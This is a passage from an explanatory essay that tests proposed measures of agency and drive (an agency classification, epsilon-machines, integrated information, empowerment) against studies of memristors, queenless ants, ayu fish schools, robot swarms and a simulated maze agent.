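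Given a smoothly varying input, the switch produced points on two fixed lines. The plain memristor kept tracing the same loop, so its output depended on its recent past, but always in the same way. The adjusting memristor's loop drifted. It also became much more sensitive when the input sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, while the plain memristor settled at a constant level. The delay between input and output was zero for the switch, small and constant for the plain memristor, and slowly growing for the adjusting memristor.

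The adjusting memristor also shows why the condition is not sufficient. It meets the definition of Class III, but it is a few equations that stabilise a current, with targets that the researchers chose. Kagan and colleagues call adaptivity at most a minimal expression of agency, and say that moral status would also require conscious agency.

It's less clear that the condition is necessary, because the classes are hard to apply. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The switch they simulated as a thermostat alternates to a fixed rhythm whatever its input, so it couldn't control a room's temperature. A working thermostat fits Class II better, because nobody could recover the temperature from its output. If it turns the heating on below 19 degrees, it gives the same output at 12 degrees as at 18.

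A more basic problem is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on what one counts as memory and what one counts as rule. If the adjusting memristor's sensitivity and baseline are treated as two more items in its memory, G becomes part of a larger rule that never changes, and the device drops to Class II. A scent trail can likewise be treated as the colony's memory, with the ants following a fixed rule, or as part of the colony's rule for choosing a branch, which every trip then rewrites. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, since it would then not be an objective feature of the system. But their test can't be applied until someone has made that choice.

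On the most natural reading, a Jasmine robot is in Class II, because its program stays the same while its battery level and priorities change. It would then fail a necessary condition for agency but still have a drive in the engineering sense. In the online "minimise surprise" swarm, the robots' scores determine which controller they run next, so the swarm would reach Class III, but only if the master robot counts as part of it.

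### The hidden states of an ant

Researchers can also infer a system's internal states from a record of its behaviour. An epsilon-machine is the smallest set of hidden states that predicts a sequence as well as its entire past would. To build one, researchers group all the histories that give the same probabilities for what happens next, and each group becomes one state. Suppose a robot either moves or rests each second. It never rests twice in a row, and after moving it is equally likely to do either. Only the last second affects what it does next, so its epsilon-machine has two states, "just moved" and "just rested". A series of fair coin tosses needs only one state, because earlier tosses don't change the odds.

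In *ϵ-Machine and ϵ-Transducer Analysis of Functional Differentiation in Ant Collectives*, Maruyama, Crosscombe and colleagues (2026) applied the method to *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, a queenless ant whose workers reproduce by cloning. They filmed 64 workers from one colony for about two hours, and 50 workers from two other colonies for five hours, in round arenas ten centimetres across. They left out foragers, which might already have had settled roles. For each second, they recorded whether an ant had moved and whether the number of ants near her had changed.

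Most of the ants formed a dense cluster while a few explored, often the same few each time. The team then used data pooled from all the ants to compare three ways of predicting whether an ant would move in the next second.

| Information used | Hidden states | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The ant's own past movements | 13 | 80.3% |
| Her past movements and changes in her neighbours | 152 | 80.4% |
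| Changes in her neighbours alone | 16 | 56.9% |

Adding information about neighbours multiplied the number of states by more than ten but improved the predictions by only a tenth of a percentage point. Neighbours may still affect what an ant does, since Maruyama and colleagues saw explorers stop when they ran into the cluster. An ant's own record already reflects such meetings, because an ant that has joined the cluster has also begun to move like the ants in it. The meetings are also rare, so a model that misses all of them loses very little accuracy. A variable can therefore add almost nothing to prediction and still be a cause. Maruyama and colleagues say that settling the matter would require adding or removing neighbours at chosen moments, which would test whether changing that variable alone changes behaviour.

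The 13 states describe individual ants, not the colony, and pooling the data only makes the description fit all the ants. The evidence for a group-level state is more indirect. In a simulation where every ant followed the pooled model that included neighbours, small groups formed and soon broke up, but no large, stable cluster appeared. In the real arenas, many clustered ants sometimes became active almost at once, and activity seemed to spread through the cluster in waves. Maruyama and colleagues suggest that the cluster has variables of its own, such as a pattern of activity across it, though they have not yet measured the waves.

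The failed simulation only weakly supports this. The model predicted only whether an ant would move or stop, so the team drew her direction and speed at random from the recorded data. Simulated ants therefore could not steer towards one another. The simulated arena also had no walls, and an ant that left on one side came back on the other. Better rules for individual ants might produce a stable cluster without any variable belonging to the group.

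More directly, researchers could build an epsilon-machine from a record of the whole colony, such as the number of ants outside the nest each minute. They could then feed the colony and see whether it moved from one of the machine's states to another.

### Integrated information in schools of fish

Tononi's theory of consciousness includes a measure that researchers have applied to groups without assuming that the groups are conscious. Integrated information, written Φ, is roughly what a system would lose if someone cut it at its weakest point. One divides the system in two, replaces the influence of one part on the other with noise, and calculates how much this changes the system's causes and effects. After trying every such cut, one takes the smallest change:

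Φ = smallest difference between the intact system and the cut system

If two fish swam without affecting each other, cutting the connection between them should change nothing, and Φ should be zero.

Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020), in *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, calculated Φ for schools of two to five ayu, a Japanese river fish. They had three or four recordings of each size of school, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The calculation needs every fish to be either on or off at each moment. In the main analysis, a fish was on if another fish was within a certain distance and inside its field of view. The team didn't know the right distance or field of view, so it tried many combinations. These are average values of Φ for two fields of view:

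| Fish in the school | Φ with a 36° blind spot | Φ with all-round vision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 1.470 | 0.391 |

Schools of two and three fish were more integrated when the fish could see all round, while schools of four and five were more integrated when the fish had a blind spot. Two older measures of shared information did not show this reversal. Niizato and colleagues connect the reversal with leadership. When exactly one fish in a school of four or five was off, it was the fish at the front 94% of the time if the fish had a blind spot. If they had all-round vision, it was the front fish 13% of the time in schools of four and 21% in schools of five.

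Part of this follows from the coding. If fish can't see behind them, the one at the front is the most likely to have no other fish in view, and so to be coded as off, whether or not the others are following it.

The reversal also depends on how a fish is coded as "on". In *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis*, a second paper from the same year, Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020) also coded each fish by its distance from the centre of the school and by how far its direction differed from the average. With this coding, the break between schools of three and four disappeared and one appeared between schools of two and three, even though the fish's behaviour was the same.

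Niizato and colleagues removed all interaction between simulated fish and expected Φ to be zero, but it was above zero and grew with group size. They suspect that the tank walls and the on/off coding contributed. Two fish that turn at the same wall can look connected although neither affects the other. A positive Φ is therefore not enough to show that a group's members interact, let alone that the group has a state of its own.

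Φ is meant to capture what would happen if someone interfered with a system, but the researchers estimated the effects of each cut from recordings of fish swimming undisturbed. Testing whether changing one variable by itself changes a real school would require an experiment, such as blocking one fish's view of the others.

### What the observer decides

The researchers in the ant and fish studies had to choose what to record. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) argue that such choices affect whether a group counts as a swarm. They discuss emergence, the appearance of a collective property through interactions among the group's members, and use the example of six objects moving steadily around a circle.

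The six objects might turn out to be parts of one rigid wheel, in which case nothing has emerged. They might be separate objects that the surroundings carry round, without affecting one another, which Vega and Nowzari call nominal emergence. Or each might be a robot that turns one way when it sees another robot ahead and the other way when it doesn't. The circle is then weak emergence, and the robots are a swarm. If an engineer has programmed the robots to circle a target and keep their spacing, Vega and Nowzari still call the circle weak emergence, but they don't call the robots a swarm, because each robot's controller is designed to make the circle.

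All four versions can trace exactly the same paths. An observer's judgment of each version depends on how finely she can see, how much of the surroundings she includes, and what she knows about the inner workings. Vega and Nowzari conclude that the terms "swarm" and "emergence" are subjective.

It seems too strong to say that there is no answer about the inner workings. An observer may not know whether she is watching a wheel or six robots, but it is one or the other, and she could find out by holding one object still. A rigid wheel would stop, drifting objects would carry on, and robots that react to one another would change course. Vega and Nowzari note that systems that look alike can behave very differently when someone disturbs them, so an observer who doesn't know the mechanism has a reason to experiment.

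A more lasting difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the robot group, because no experiment shows whether the nest computer does. If the computer is included, the group has a variable that registers its shortage of energy; otherwise, it has an outside controller. The practical solution is to state the boundary along with the result, since "the robots and the nest computer together have a drive" and "the robots alone do not" can both be true.

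### Complexity without a goal

None of these measures was designed to detect a motive, and a system can score high on one without wanting anything. When Maruyama and colleagues modeled each ant separately, the explorers' models needed many hidden states and the clustered ants' models few. In the pooled model, an explorer's steady walking took up a single state. Neither count shows whether she was looking for food. The school of five fish had a much higher Φ than the school of two, but there is no reason to think it wanted anything more strongly. A system with a drive could also score low, because a drive can be as simple as one number and a threshold.

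The ability to control outcomes is also different from caring about them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe a simulated agent in a maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can enter either arm, where it then has to stay, or first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. It chooses actions by combining its beliefs, which are probabilities, with a separate set of preferences. It clearly compares possible outcomes, although it is not a group.

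They measure the agent's control by its "empowerment", which here depends on how many of its actions lead to results it can tell apart:

empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable actions)

At the start, the left and right arms offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action and visiting the cue counts as another. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 2, or 1 bit. After the agent has entered an arm, all its actions have the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. After it has seen the cue, all three actions have different expected results, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

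This score depends on coding too. In a standard version of the maze that also records the agent's position, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. The score leaves out preferences, so an agent with the same beliefs that didn't care whether it got cheese or a shock would still score 1.585 bits after the cue.

To compare outcomes in this way, a group would need a record of what each option leads to and another of how valuable each result is, and both would have to affect what the members do. A researcher could then change only the value of one result, as devaluation does with a rat's food. Looking for a drive is simpler. She could measure the same variable in a hungry colony and a well-fed one, then change only that variable and see whether foraging changed. She could learn nothing about hunger from waves of activity that passed through both colonies in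 the same way, however intricate they were.
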